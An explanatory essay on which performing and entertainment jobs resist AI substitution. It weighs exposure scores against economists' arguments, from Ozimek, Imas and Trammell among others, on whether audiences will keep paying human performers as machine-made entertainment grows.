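# Which Performing and Entertainment Jobs Are Most Resistant to AI, and Why

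## What it means for a performer's job to resist AI

Performing and entertainment jobs are those in which people are paid to act, sing, play music, dance, model, compete or referee, either live or for a recording. AI systems can now generate faces, voices, songs and stories, and some of this output competes directly with those jobs. A performer's job resists AI to the degree that people can still earn a living from it once AI produces something similar.

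### Two reasons a job might survive

A job may resist AI because AI cannot do it. Benjamin Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, argues in Angelo and Lichtenberg's (2026) *Fortune* article, *In the AI economy, the 'weirdness premium' will set you apart*, that unusual occupations are hard to automate because they produce little data and AI models learn well only from huge amounts of it. He points to the self-driving cars that Waymo tested in Australia, which kept hitting kangaroos because their training data contained none. This protection lasts only until somebody collects the data or finds a method that needs less of it. It also offers little to performers, because actors, musicians and writers have spent more than a century producing recordings and books, and developers trained their generative models on that kind of material.

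A job may also survive because buyers don't want a machine to do it, however well the machine does it. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School studied such objections in a survey. In their abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), they distinguish objections to AI's performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist whatever it can do. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, the 2,357 Americans surveyed accepted automating about 30% of 940 occupations with today's AI, and 58% when asked to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a person. So roughly two fifths of their refusals disappeared when they imagined better, cheaper AI. These are opinions about what ought to happen, though, and a person who disapproves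 of a synthetic singer may still play the song.

Employers face the same gap between what software can do and what customers will accept. SHRM's *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026), a report from the American association of human-resources managers, estimates that 20% of US employment is in jobs that are already at least half automated. Only 5.1% of employment is in jobs that are at least half automated and also have no nontechnical barriers, such as client preference, to replacing the worker.

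For recorded performance, the technical barrier has mostly gone. In late 2026, video generators turn text or a still picture into photorealistic scenes in which people move and speak in time with the sound, and people make longer pieces by combining many such shots. Voice tools read any script in an invented voice or in a real person's voice cloned from a short recording. Music generators produce a finished song, with lyrics, singing and accompaniment, from a line of text. Language models write scripts, short stories and whole novels. All of these tools produce files, and putting a body on a stage or a pitch would also take a robot or a projection. Live performers therefore still have some technical protection, while recorded performers depend almost entirely on what buyers want.

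### What the audience is paying for

What the buyer wants depends on what the performer sells, and a job title is a poor guide to that.

Stage actors, athletes and touring musicians sell their presence at an event. They perform in the same room as the audience, or at least live and with the outcome still unknown, as in a televised match. An AI replacement would have to appear at the event in their place, and the audience would usually notice.

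Film stars and recording artists sell recorded performances by people the audience knows. AI can generate the images and sound, but it can't create the familiarity that audiences build with a performer over years. It can draw on that familiarity, however, through a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of a real, identifiable person's face, body or voice.

Extras, narrators and session musicians sell recorded performances by people the audience does not know. Few viewers could name an extra in a restaurant scene or the cellist behind a singer, and few would miss them. The same is true of most photographic models and many writers of commercial fiction, whose readers may buy by genre and forget the author's name, though famous novelists are more like film stars.

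The same performer often does more than one kind of work. A violinist may play a concert on Saturday and record an anonymous film score on Monday. AI could take over the film work and leave the concert work intact, but if she needs both fees to pay the rent, she would have to give up concerts as well.

### Four ways the work can shrink

Substitution happens when AI does work, or satisfies demand, that would otherwise have paid a human. It can reach a performer by four routes:

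- A synthetic performer, meaning a generated character that copies no single real person, takes the role. An advertiser fills a kitchen with an invented family.
- A digital replica of the performer takes it. A studio scans an extra once and puts the scan in a dozen later crowds.
- The audience spends its time on something else. Viewers take to generated serials on their phones, and a broadcaster cancels a drama.
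- The job remains but pays less. A publisher that used to hire a narrator for a whole audiobook now hires one to correct a generated reading.

Some of these routes are easier to see than others. A performer who loses a part to a synthetic face can sometimes point to the advertisement it appears in. When the audience drifts away, no employer has decided to automate anything, and the loss looks like ordinary poor ratings. Pay cuts do not appear in job counts.

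### How researchers score occupations

Most rankings of jobs by their openness to AI rest on exposure scores. An exposure score is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. Researchers usually start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks more than 900 occupations into lists of tasks. A human rater or, more often now, a language model then judges each task: would access to AI let the worker finish it in half the time, at the same quality? Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the usual scale. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system is enough by itself, one half if the gain would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average:

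exposure = sum of the task scores ÷ number of tasks

O\*NET lists 14 tasks for dancers. In the most widely used ratings, one task gets half a point and the other thirteen get zero, so dancers score 0.5 ÷ 14, or 0.036. Some researchers, including Mouchel and colleagues, also weight each task by the time it takes.

Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors produced those ratings in 2023, in a project led from OpenAI, and economists still rely on them. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reprints the results by occupation. An older paper, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations completely. Frey and Osborne marked 70 occupations by hand as computerisable or not, then trained a statistical classifier to extend those judgements to the rest, using O\*NET ratings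 of qualities such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. Here are both sets of figures for six performing occupations.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation (2013) | Exposure to language models (2023 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians and singers | 0.074 | 0.433 |
| Dancers | 0.13 | 0.036 |
| Athletes | 0.28 | 0.000 |
| Actors | 0.37 | 0.184 |
| Fashion and photographic models | 0.98 | 0.250 |
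| Umpires and referees | 0.98 | 0.344 |

Musicians go from the safest of the six to the most exposed, partly because the two columns measure different things. The 2013 column covers full automation by any computer-controlled equipment, while the 2023 column covers help from a language model with single tasks. But some numbers within each column are also odd. Frey and Osborne had marked athletes by hand as not computerisable, and their classifier still gave athletes 0.28. In the 2023 ratings, actors tie with amusement-park attendants, athletes tie with dishwashers, and musicians score within a thousandth of lawyers. Creative writers score 0.875, far above every performer in the table.

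Some studies from 2025 and 2026 changed the method by measuring what people actually do with AI. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, uses conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to calculate an "applicability score". The score combines how often an activity comes up, how often Copilot completes it and how much of it Copilot covers. In March 2026 Anthropic, Claude's developer, published a measure that counts a task only if it was feasible according to the 2023 ratings and people use Claude for it at work. On that measure, 30% of US workers had no exposure, among them bartenders, lifeguards and dressing-room attendants.

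Others have rated the tasks again with newer models and stricter rules about physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) sets about 43% of O\*NET tasks to zero as physically infeasible. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate the tasks and told them to give zero to any task that is mainly physical or has to happen in person. Scores fell most for jobs that depend on the body or on live interaction. The score for court reporters dropped by three quarters of a point, to 0.21, and the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to nearly zero. Under rules like these, most of what a dancer, an athlete or a stage actor does is rated zero, so their scores should stay low however good generative models become.

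### Why a task score cannot settle the matter

For recorded work, that zero is misleading. One O\*NET task that Frey and Osborne quote for actors is interpreting emotions and situations through body movements, facial expressions and gestures. A rater who asks whether a chatbot would let an actor do this in half the time will sensibly answer no. But a film producer deciding whether to hire the actor can use a video generator to supply the gesture without anyone making it. The scoring method measures help to the worker, while most of the threat to an extra or a narrator comes from a tool that the worker never uses. Usage data miss this threat too, because a studio that generates its crowd in a video program does not appear in a chatbot's logs.

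The method also does not separate the three kinds of performing work. O\*NET has one entry for actors, so the 0.184 applies equally to a film star, a stage lead and a background extra.

These measures also leave out what the buyer wants, sometimes deliberately. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and they listed public acceptance among the factors they left out. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, objects more generally in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) that exposure measures concern whether a machine can perform a task and ignore which function the human supplies. Gan then divides work into producing an output and judging whether it is correct. That division is useful for analyzing accountants' work, but a singer whose audience came to see her supplies something outside both categories, which no list of tasks includes.

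The scores are also less reliable than their three decimal places imply. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and co-authors gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical skill, as many musicians' and actors' jobs do. The half point given to tasks that need extra software matters as much. When Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit from zero to a full point, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. They think researchers have to choose the value because no data can settle it.

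Even a sound exposure score would not predict job losses. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Frank and colleagues did find worsening prospects in exposed occupations, but the decline began in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. For performers, I would trust the scores only to show which jobs consist largely of writing and paperwork that a language model can speed up.

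For performers, the scores show only how much of the job is writing, planning and paperwork that a language model can speed up.

### Two terms from economics

On the buyer's side, what matters is willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for something. Researchers measure it best in experiments where participants' answers can cost them real money, because people overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical.

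Audiences' preference for human performers protects a job only where it is strong enough, or shared by enough people, to cover what the performer costs. Suppose a listener would pay up to $10 for an audiobook with a human narrator and up to $7 for the same book in a synthetic voice. She will buy the human version only if it costs less than $3 more. If the narrator adds $3,000 to the cost of production, that comes to 30 cents a copy with 10,000 listeners like her, and the narrator keeps the job. With 500 listeners it comes to $6 a copy, and the publisher uses the synthetic voice, even though all of them would prefer a human narrator.

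Labour share is the part of all income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital such as studios, song catalogues and software. If a film brings in $10 million and $6 million of that goes to the people who made it, labour's share is 60%. If the studio uses AI to generate extras and minor voices, it may earn just as much from the film but pay workers less, which lowers labour's share. Economists usually apply the term to a whole country, to see whether people in general still live by working. Labour share doesn't measure how pay is divided among workers, and in entertainment a few famous people can take most of it.

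## The case that audiences pay for a particular human being

Some buyers would pay more for a human performer than for an equally skilled machine. Since 2024, a journalist and two economists have argued that this preference is strong enough to keep large numbers of people, including performers, in work. Their reasons differ, and each applies better to some kinds of performer than to others.

### What people are and what they can do

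In *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI* (2024), Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind the newsletter Understanding AI, accepts that AI will eventually manage any specific cognitive task. He argues that this doesn't make people replaceable, because some of what makes them valuable is "more related to what we are than what we can do". An app could design the same exercises as his personal trainer for much less money, but Lee goes to the gym partly because a person will be disappointed if he doesn't. He adds that human attention is scarce, because somebody who gives you an hour can't give it to anyone else, while software can talk to thousands of people at once.

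Lee's examples are trainers, nannies, waiters, lawyers and salespeople, who all know that the customer is there, whereas a film star doesn't know that most viewers exist. So his argument fits a cabaret singer who takes requests, or a wedding band, better than it fits the most famous performers, who must have some other source of protection.

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, looks instead at jobs that could have been automated long ago. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, he points out that hotels still hire pianists more than a century after the player piano was invented, and that bars pay bad bands although customers could hear the best recordings for almost nothing. More than 200,000 people work as musicians or composers in the United States, the highest number since at least 1850. He expects film actors and Broadway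 to last as well, because audiences would rather be impressed by talented people than by machines.

Ozimek calls this quality "the human touch" and thinks it is a normal good, the economist's term for something people buy more of as their incomes rise. Expensive restaurants, for instance, employ more staff per table than cheap ones and are less likely to hand diners a tablet. He admits that hard evidence is scarce, and that lower costs or higher quality can outweigh the human touch, as they did when recorded sound replaced the musicians who accompanied silent films.

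His head counts are weaker evidence than they look. A reader commented on the essay that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 while the number of musicians has grown only about two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many musicians per person. Ozimek also cites the 67,500 travel agents still working despite online booking. But according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, a 2026 reply to Imas, employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Those who stayed moved upmarket, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average.

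### Achievement within human limits

"The human touch" covers at least five separate things a buyer might value: an achievement, a bond with a known person, presence in the same room, exclusivity, and the story behind a work. Philosophers of art have studied achievement most closely, mainly by asking what is wrong with a forgery.

The writer Arthur Koestler and the philosopher Alfred Lessing thought nothing was aesthetically wrong with a forgery. In their view, a buyer who rejects a fake that looks exactly like the original is confused or a snob. The philosopher Denis Dutton answered them with an example in *Artistic Crimes* (1979). Smith is thrilled by a pianist's speed and control in a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, until Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the recording sounds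 the same as before.

Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because Smith was listening to something a person had done, and part of doing it well is producing the notes with ten fingers. Dutton extends the point to every art. A painting or a novel is also the end product of a human performance, in which somebody solved problems with limited means, and a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what that person achieved. Dutton quotes another philosopher, Kendall Walton, who said that a believer may see God's hand in the Grand Canyon, but for an all-powerful being the canyon is "too easy to be impressive". For the same reason, it is hard to be impressed by an AI program that can play any piece at any speed.

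Dutton's argument protects performers less than it first appears to. He accepts that technology changes what counts as an achievement. If sped-up recordings became normal, he wrote, listeners would admire the engineers, and he would not object so long as listeners knew what they were hearing. By the same reasoning, audiences could come to admire the person who directs a video generator. He also grants that we can enjoy something without admiring it, such as a pleasantly shaped piece of driftwood. Much of the music played in kitchens and shops is for people who only want a pleasant sound, and a generated track may be enough for them.

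Audiences also have to know what they are hearing. Irvin (2007) argued in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* that undetected fakes gradually distort people's understanding of genuine works, a harm that earlier accounts had missed. Something similar could happen to performers. Listeners who had unknowingly heard hundreds of doctored recordings would probably start to find honest pianists slow.

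Achievement best protects performers from AI when audiences can see their human limits and trust that those limits are real. This protects athletes, dancers, acrobats and concert soloists, as well as chess players, whose games people still follow although computers play far better. Film actors have less of this protection because viewers already expect stunt doubles, editing and effects.

### Bonds, presence, exclusivity and stories

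The audience's bond with a known person is the main thing that protects film stars and recording artists from AI. It protects them even when the audience never sees them in person, but a studio can exploit the same bond by using a digital replica.

Presence, by contrast, requires a performer in the room, but it matters much less who that is. This is why Ozimek's bad bands get bookings. *Why Swiss watches and Taylor Swift are AGI-proof*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for the value of presence using Swift's Eras Tour, the first tour to take in more than $1 billion. Good headphones at home give better sound than a stadium, so her fans were paying for something besides the music. Part of that was one another's company, including the costumes and the friendship bracelets they swapped. One reader asked whether Swift herself was essential if the fans supply so much of the value. Another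 answered that people come because the artist is there and can react to the crowd, even if most of them are watching her on a screen.

Exclusivity is the source of value that Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, has done most to measure. In experiments he ran with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random part of the group would be unable to buy it. Participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off, and the exclusion was random, so they could not infer anything about quality from it. They seem simply to have wanted what others couldn't have.

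That result doesn't depend on a human maker, since a factory can limit an edition too. Imas links exclusivity to human work through a further experiment with art prints, in which exclusivity added much less value to AI-made work than to human-made work. For performers, exclusivity raises the price of a front-row seat or a private concert, but not of a recording, which millions of people can play at once. It also can't support mass employment, because a thing that everybody owns is no longer exclusive. *Why Swiss watches and Taylor Swift are AGI-proof* puts the market for personal luxury goods at $362 billion in 2023, about 0.3% of world output.

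The story behind a work is the last of the five. Ozimek recalls a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy, even though the picture looked the same as before. The story also matters to the value of a memoir or an album about the singer's own divorce. Unlike presence, it still matters in a recording, and it can matter after the performer dies. But the audience has to know the story and believe it, so it helps named authors and songwriters far more than people who work without a credit.

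Roughly, the five divide among performers like this:

| Performer | Achievement | Known person | Presence | Exclusivity | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous touring musicians | yes | yes | yes | yes | often |
| Bar and wedding bands | some | locally | yes | little | rarely |
| Stage actors | yes | leads only | yes | some | rarely |
| Dancers | yes | a few | yes | some | rarely |
| Athletes | yes | stars | yes | some | often |
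| Film stars | some | yes | no | no | some |
| Recording artists | some | yes | no | no | often |
| Novelists | some | if famous | no | no | often |
| Extras, narrators, session musicians, photographic models | seldom noticed | no | no | no | no |

### How cheaper goods could pay for more human work

So far the argument shows only that some buyers value human performers now. Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* (April 2026) adds a reason why they might spend more on them as AI improves. It is about what he calls the relational sector, the part of the economy where the human provider is part of what the buyer values. Soon after publishing it, Imas became Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.

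Imas argues that AI makes ordinary goods cheaper to produce, so their prices fall and the same pay buys more, which raises people's real income. As people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on goods with a high income elasticity, meaning goods on which spending grows faster than income. He expects human-made goods and services to be among these, because the wish to have what others lack is comparative and therefore hard to satisfy.

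He then adds an effect that William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s while studying the performing arts. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, yet musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere or they will leave. So live music grows more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people keep buying it, it takes a growing share of their spending.

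Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year, with $45,000 going to ordinary goods and $5,000 to services where the human provider matters, such as concerts, restaurants and a tutor. If AI halves the price of the ordinary goods, the same purchases cost $27,500, leaving $22,500. If the household spends half of that on more concerts and tutoring, the share of its budget spent on such services rises from 10% to 32.5%.

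Imas supports the argument with the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, with a wider gap for in-person dining, entertainment and education. But the entertainment figure is a poor guide to spending on performers, because the survey counts televisions, pets and toys as entertainment along with tickets. Imas also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

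### What the 75% figure measures

Imas's main historical evidence is *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), a study of why workers in 39 countries moved out of farming and, later, into services after the Second World War. It separates the effect of changes in relative prices, which occurred as some sectors became more productive than others, from the effect of rising incomes, which changed what people wanted even at the same relative prices. Imas reports the paper's estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of the shift.

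That number comes from the 2019 revision of a working paper first circulated as Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015). Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) lowered it to "over 73%" in a later manuscript, and the published abstract says only that income effects explain "the bulk". To get the 73%, they calculated how much of the variation their model predicted within countries, in services employment relative to manufacturing, would come from prices alone. The answer was 27%, and they attributed the rest to income. For farming relative to manufacturing, prices alone produced only 2%. The percentages are thus shares of what the model predicts, and the model fits the actual data much better for farming than for services. The economist Timo Boppart, using US data and a different model of demand, had found that income and prices mattered about equally.

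Even on Boppart's estimate, rising incomes matter a good deal. The larger difficulty for performers is that Comin and colleagues divide their main analysis into only three sectors: agriculture, manufacturing and services. In their US household data, a 10% rise in total spending went with a rise of about 12% in spending on services, 8% on manufactured goods and 4% on farm products. But services include phone contracts and subscriptions to apps full of generated serials as well as theatre tickets. When Comin and colleagues split the sectors more finely, income elasticities varied substantially within services. Their work supports the claim that richer people buy more services, but it doesn't directly support the claim Imas needs, that richer people buy more services *because a human performs them*.

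Imas argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He writes that labour's share of income "may well shrink as automation progresses", and he thinks the outlook is more worrying for poorer countries, which live by making commodities for rich ones. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the performer "the wrong reference class" for his argument. He had in mind jobs like a doctor's, where AI might take over the paperwork while patients still pay to hear the diagnosis from a person. The education, care and hospitality work he counts as relational employs nearly 50 million Americans, very few of them performers.

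### New goods and unknown performers

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from how rich households spend today to how everyone will spend in the future. Today's rich can choose only among goods that already exist. If the household in the example above spent its spare $22,500 on a new kind of automated entertainment, the human share of its budget would stay at 10%. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, made this objection in reply to Imas, and it is the basis of the rival view that audiences will prefer new machine-made products.

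Comin and colleagues give a reason to take the objection seriously. They stress that nothing is a luxury by nature, because it depends on how rich people are and what else they can buy. They estimate that in 2000, manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania, where spending on them grew faster than total spending, and a necessity in the Netherlands, where it grew more slowly. Concerts and handmade clothes could also change from luxuries to necessities as countries get richer.

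Imas answers that the desire for status never runs out, and that even billionaires, who can buy anything, spend heavily on handmade clothes and on art by particular people. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects spending on human work to vanish. But people can also seek status through other scarce things, so they could spend their extra money on beachfront houses as easily as on dancers. Imas himself notes that land and energy may take up much of people's income.

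Demand for human performers also depends on audiences having money to spend. A columnist in The Irish Times pointed out in May 2026 that if the gains from automation go to a small group, many people could have to compete to please a few rich patrons. Performers have lived on patronage before, but it supports far fewer of them than a large paying public does.

The other weak point is that a preference for people in general does not protect a performer nobody knows. Imas told Patel that his account works only if replacing the human lowers the value of the output to the buyer. Replacing the lead in a play plainly does, but most viewers would never find out that an extra in the background of a film had been replaced. The same columnist cited research in which people thought less of a sender when they learned that AI had written the message, but did not suspect it when nobody told them. Some illustrators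 now film themselves drawing so that customers can see who did the work. An audiobook narrator could do the same, but an extra or a session musician has no direct customer to show.

Unknown performers are better protected from AI when they appear live, because the audience can see that they are human. But the bar owner hires the band, so customers' enjoyment of live music leads to paid work only if it increases the bar's revenue.

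Listeners who refuse machine-made music do not necessarily create work for living musicians either. A listener who wants only human singers can choose from more than a century of recordings, most of them by people no one will need to pay for another session.

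## The case that audiences will prefer new machine-made entertainment

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (March 2026), Trammell accepts that people like human performers and will go on liking them. He still expects performers and other workers to end up with a tiny share of total spending, because machines will keep inventing other things to enjoy. On this view, a machine can take a singer's audience without imitating her if it offers something people would rather do that evening.

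He calls a concert a "human-intrinsic" good, meaning that buyers accept it as the real thing only if a human provides it. He also assumes that machines will eventually do everything people can, including starting businesses, inventing products and guessing what customers will like.

His conclusion is about labour's share of income, which can fall even while the amount workers earn rises. He notes that in the simplest models of a fully automated economy, wages rise because people can trade with the owners of an enormous stock of machines. He thinks wages could also fall to zero, and he takes no position on which will happen. So even if he is right about shares, singers might earn more than they do now.

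### How human work could take nearly all the money

Trammell begins by making his opponents' case for them. Economists describe what people like with a utility function, a formula that turns a bundle of goods into a number for how satisfied somebody is. His is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human performance, and e is about 2.718. Each bracket starts at zero and rises towards 1 without reaching it, so machine-made goods can add almost 10 to a person's satisfaction and human performance almost 1. The formula doesn't assume a strong taste for performers, since a person with no human performance at all can still get almost 10 of a possible 11.

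Now hold L at 1, because the number of people is limited, and let K grow. Buyers adjust their spending until the last dollar brings the same satisfaction wherever they spend it, so the price of each good settles in proportion to the value of one more unit. For machine-made goods that value is 10e^(−K). For human performance it is e^(−1), or 0.37, however large K becomes. Multiplying each value by the quantity gives the spending:

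| K | Value of one more unit of K | Spending on K | Spending on human performance | Human share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between K = 5 and K = 10, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but the value of one more unit drops to about 1/150 of its earlier level, so total spending on them falls sharply. People enjoy the performers no more than before, but performers receive 99% of the money because people have so much of everything else that they'd pay almost nothing for more. Trammell imagines warehouses full of luxury cars, clothes and fresh food, with robots that cook better than the best chefs. Anyone who likes concerts even slightly would then choose a ticket over doubling the warehouse's contents again.

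Under the same formula, human performance is a luxury. Suppose the average person has a budget of 1 and consumes 5 units of K and 1 of L, so that a unit of K costs about 0.1 and a unit of L about 0.5. Someone with a budget below 0.38 buys no human performance, while someone with an enormous budget spends about five sixths of it on performers. Imas's evidence on rich households fits this pattern, and Trammell doesn't dispute it.

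He also thinks standard economic models hide the possibility. Most lump all goods into a single "output" and assume that people spend in the same proportions however rich they are, which rules out luxuries.

### People have only so many evenings

That formula leaves out the time it takes to enjoy things. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965 that the time spent consuming something is often worth more than the money paid for it. A $15 novel that takes ten hours to read costs a reader $215 if her next-best pastime is worth $20 an hour to her, and giving the novel away would remove only $15 of that. If AI-generated serials become so good that her next-best hour is worth $40, the novel costs her $415, and no cut in the author's fee will bring her back.

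Trammell writes that he would pay not to watch most films, including many he would mildly enjoy. He compares human entertainers to horses, which most people would not go back to riding even if the rides were free. To put time into the mathematics, he changes the formula:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L now means the fraction of a person's time that goes to human performance, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. An hour with a human performer is always worth 1. An hour with machines is worth N(1 − e^(−K)), which rises as machine-made goods become better or more plentiful. Once that value passes 1, the best choice is L = 0, meaning no time with human performers.

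With N = 1.5 and K = 1, an hour with machines is worth 0.95, so the person spends all her time on human performance. At K = 2 it is worth 1.30, and she spends none. She switches at K = 1.1. In the earlier formula, raising K from 1 to 2 increased the performers' share of spending from 9% to 12%. Here it takes away their entire audience, even though human performance is as good as before.

The jump from everything to nothing occurs because the formula treats the tenth hour of a pastime as being as enjoyable as the first, whereas real people tire of things. If satisfaction from each pastime instead rises with the square root of the time spent on it, the person with N = 1.5 gives performers 53% of her time at K = 1, 37% at K = 2, and 31% when K is very large. For that last share to fall to 1%, N would have to be about 10, meaning that machines offered ten times as much enjoyment for the same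 time. So competition for time alone would shrink human performance but not abolish it, unless machine-made entertainment also kept improving by large multiples.

Trammell's own evidence on time comes from entertainment that people already buy. They spend far more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more, and he expects both to lose ground to new entertainment if it is astonishing enough. The comparison shows that entertainment millions can watch at once takes money from entertainment on a stage. But films employ actors too, so it doesn't show audiences leaving human performers for entertainment without any.

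He considers two ways around the shortage of time. One is to take in a lot of human work at once, for example by hearing a song that took years to write, played by someone who practised for decades. He expects this to help exceptional musicians. The other is for producers to add a trivial human step to a mostly automated product, so that buyers get some human work without giving up any quality. He doubts that many people would care about a machine-made sweater with a single human stitch.

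### Why Coca-Cola lost most of the soda market

Trammell's other main reason is that people and machines keep inventing new products. He imagines a market with only two sodas, Coke and 7Up. If the supply of Coke stayed fixed while 7Up became endlessly plentiful, the price of 7Up would collapse and Coke would take most of the money, just as performers do in his first formula. In the real market, Coca-Cola Original fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20%. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), citing the trade publication Beverage Digest, put its share at 18.5% in 2025, still ahead of second-place Dr Pepper at 8.8%.

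Coke lost share because its competitors brought out new drinks rather than just making more 7Up. Each new drink was sold in limited quantity and drew some of the people who might have paid more for another Coke. Coca-Cola was in a stronger position than workers are because it could choose how much to sell. Workers could match it only if everyone in every industry joined one union that set the supply of labour to maximize total pay.

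One objection is that taste in soda is a poor guide to feelings about people. Trammell replies that identity matters for drinks too. Some customers pay extra for beer actually brewed by Trappist monks, or for champagne from Champagne, and new drinks have still gained on the old ones. A better objection is that Coke's share can fall without its sales falling. Trammell says the supply of soda per American has multiplied. If it had tripled, 18.5% of the new market would be slightly more than 50% of the old one. Performers could also lose share without losing work.

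To show the effect over a longer period, he goes back to Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra money on singers. A thousand years of growth later, spending on everything other than singing is still essentially 100%. People went on to invent cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Trammell writes this into the formula by letting N stand for the range of products that exist:

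u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With L fixed at 1, human performance gets half of all spending when K and N are both 1. If K grows to 10 and N stays at 1 because nobody invents anything, it gets 99.9%. If N also grows to 10, it gets 9%, and when K and N are both 100, it gets 1%. So the outcome depends on whether new products arrive about as fast as the stock of machines grows.

Computing has behaved in both ways. Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, although the number of transistors has grown more than a trillionfold. Trammell jokes that the value of computation halves every 18 months as we run out of uses for it. But Patel also points out that in June 2026 an H100, an Nvidia chip for running AI, cost more to rent than three years earlier, because better AI models had created new uses for it.

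Trammell's evidence for the economy as a whole comes from the same study by Hubmer that Imas cites on richer households. The study also found that machines and equipment had become cheaper in the United States. Under Trammell's first formula, cheaper machines and richer households should both have raised labour's share, but it fell, which Hubmer attributes to technology. Imas replies that the fall may be an artefact of changes in accounting rules over the past 30 to 40 years, since one economist who held the rules constant found no decline. If so, Trammell loses his best statistical evidence but still has the example of the Mongolian singers.

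One of his comparisons is weak for a different reason. He values the Mona Lisa at about $900 million in today's money, less than the $1.2 billion or so that *The Da Vinci Code* took in cinemas after the same adjustment. The film is newer and more widely available than the painting, but it has a human cast led by Tom Hanks, so the comparison shows one kind of human work overtaking another.

### Where else the money could go

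Human performers will compete with more than new entertainment for the money people save as goods get cheaper. Trammell lists other things that will stay scarce, such as natural resources, historical artefacts, uncrowded beaches and patented products. Mining alone accounts for 1.2% of US GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation.

In some fields, people keep spending because their rivals do. When both sides in a lawsuit can afford unlimited legal work, each may keep buying more, and the same goes for weapons, cybersecurity and marketing. Some other wishes have no natural limit. For example, a rich philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible could spend any amount on computers.

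Trammell also argues that competition for status can reduce demand for handmade things, because the rich can compete by owning productive things too, such as sports teams, media companies, and the space companies of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. People who prefer this kind of competition save more, so over time they hold more of the wealth and their tastes have more influence on the economy. Sports teams fit his argument poorly, though, because a billionaire who buys a football club for status still has to pay the footballers.

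### How small entertainment is today

Trammell puts arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of US GDP, and the sector's pay at under 0.6%, to show how far human performance has to grow before it could support a whole economy. Even these figures overstate performers' part, because the sector includes casinos, amusement parks, gyms and similar businesses. According to official US statistics in *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), those businesses made up 0.5% of GDP in 2023, while performing arts, spectator sports and museums together made up 0.6%.

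Pay in that second group is lower still. It totaled $82.6 billion in 2023, about 0.3% of GDP, including pay for ushers, curators and office staff (St. Louis Fed, *Compensation of employees*, 2025). That was 47% of the $175.4 billion the group added to the economy (St. Louis Fed, *Gross Domestic Product*, 2025).

Compensation of employees also excludes the earnings of the self-employed, and many musicians and actors work for themselves. The figures leave out film and sound recording too, another 0.4% of GDP, because statisticians count them under a different heading. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* (2025) uses a much wider definition that includes design services and arts education, and arrives at 4.2% of GDP, or $1.17 trillion, most of which never reaches performers.

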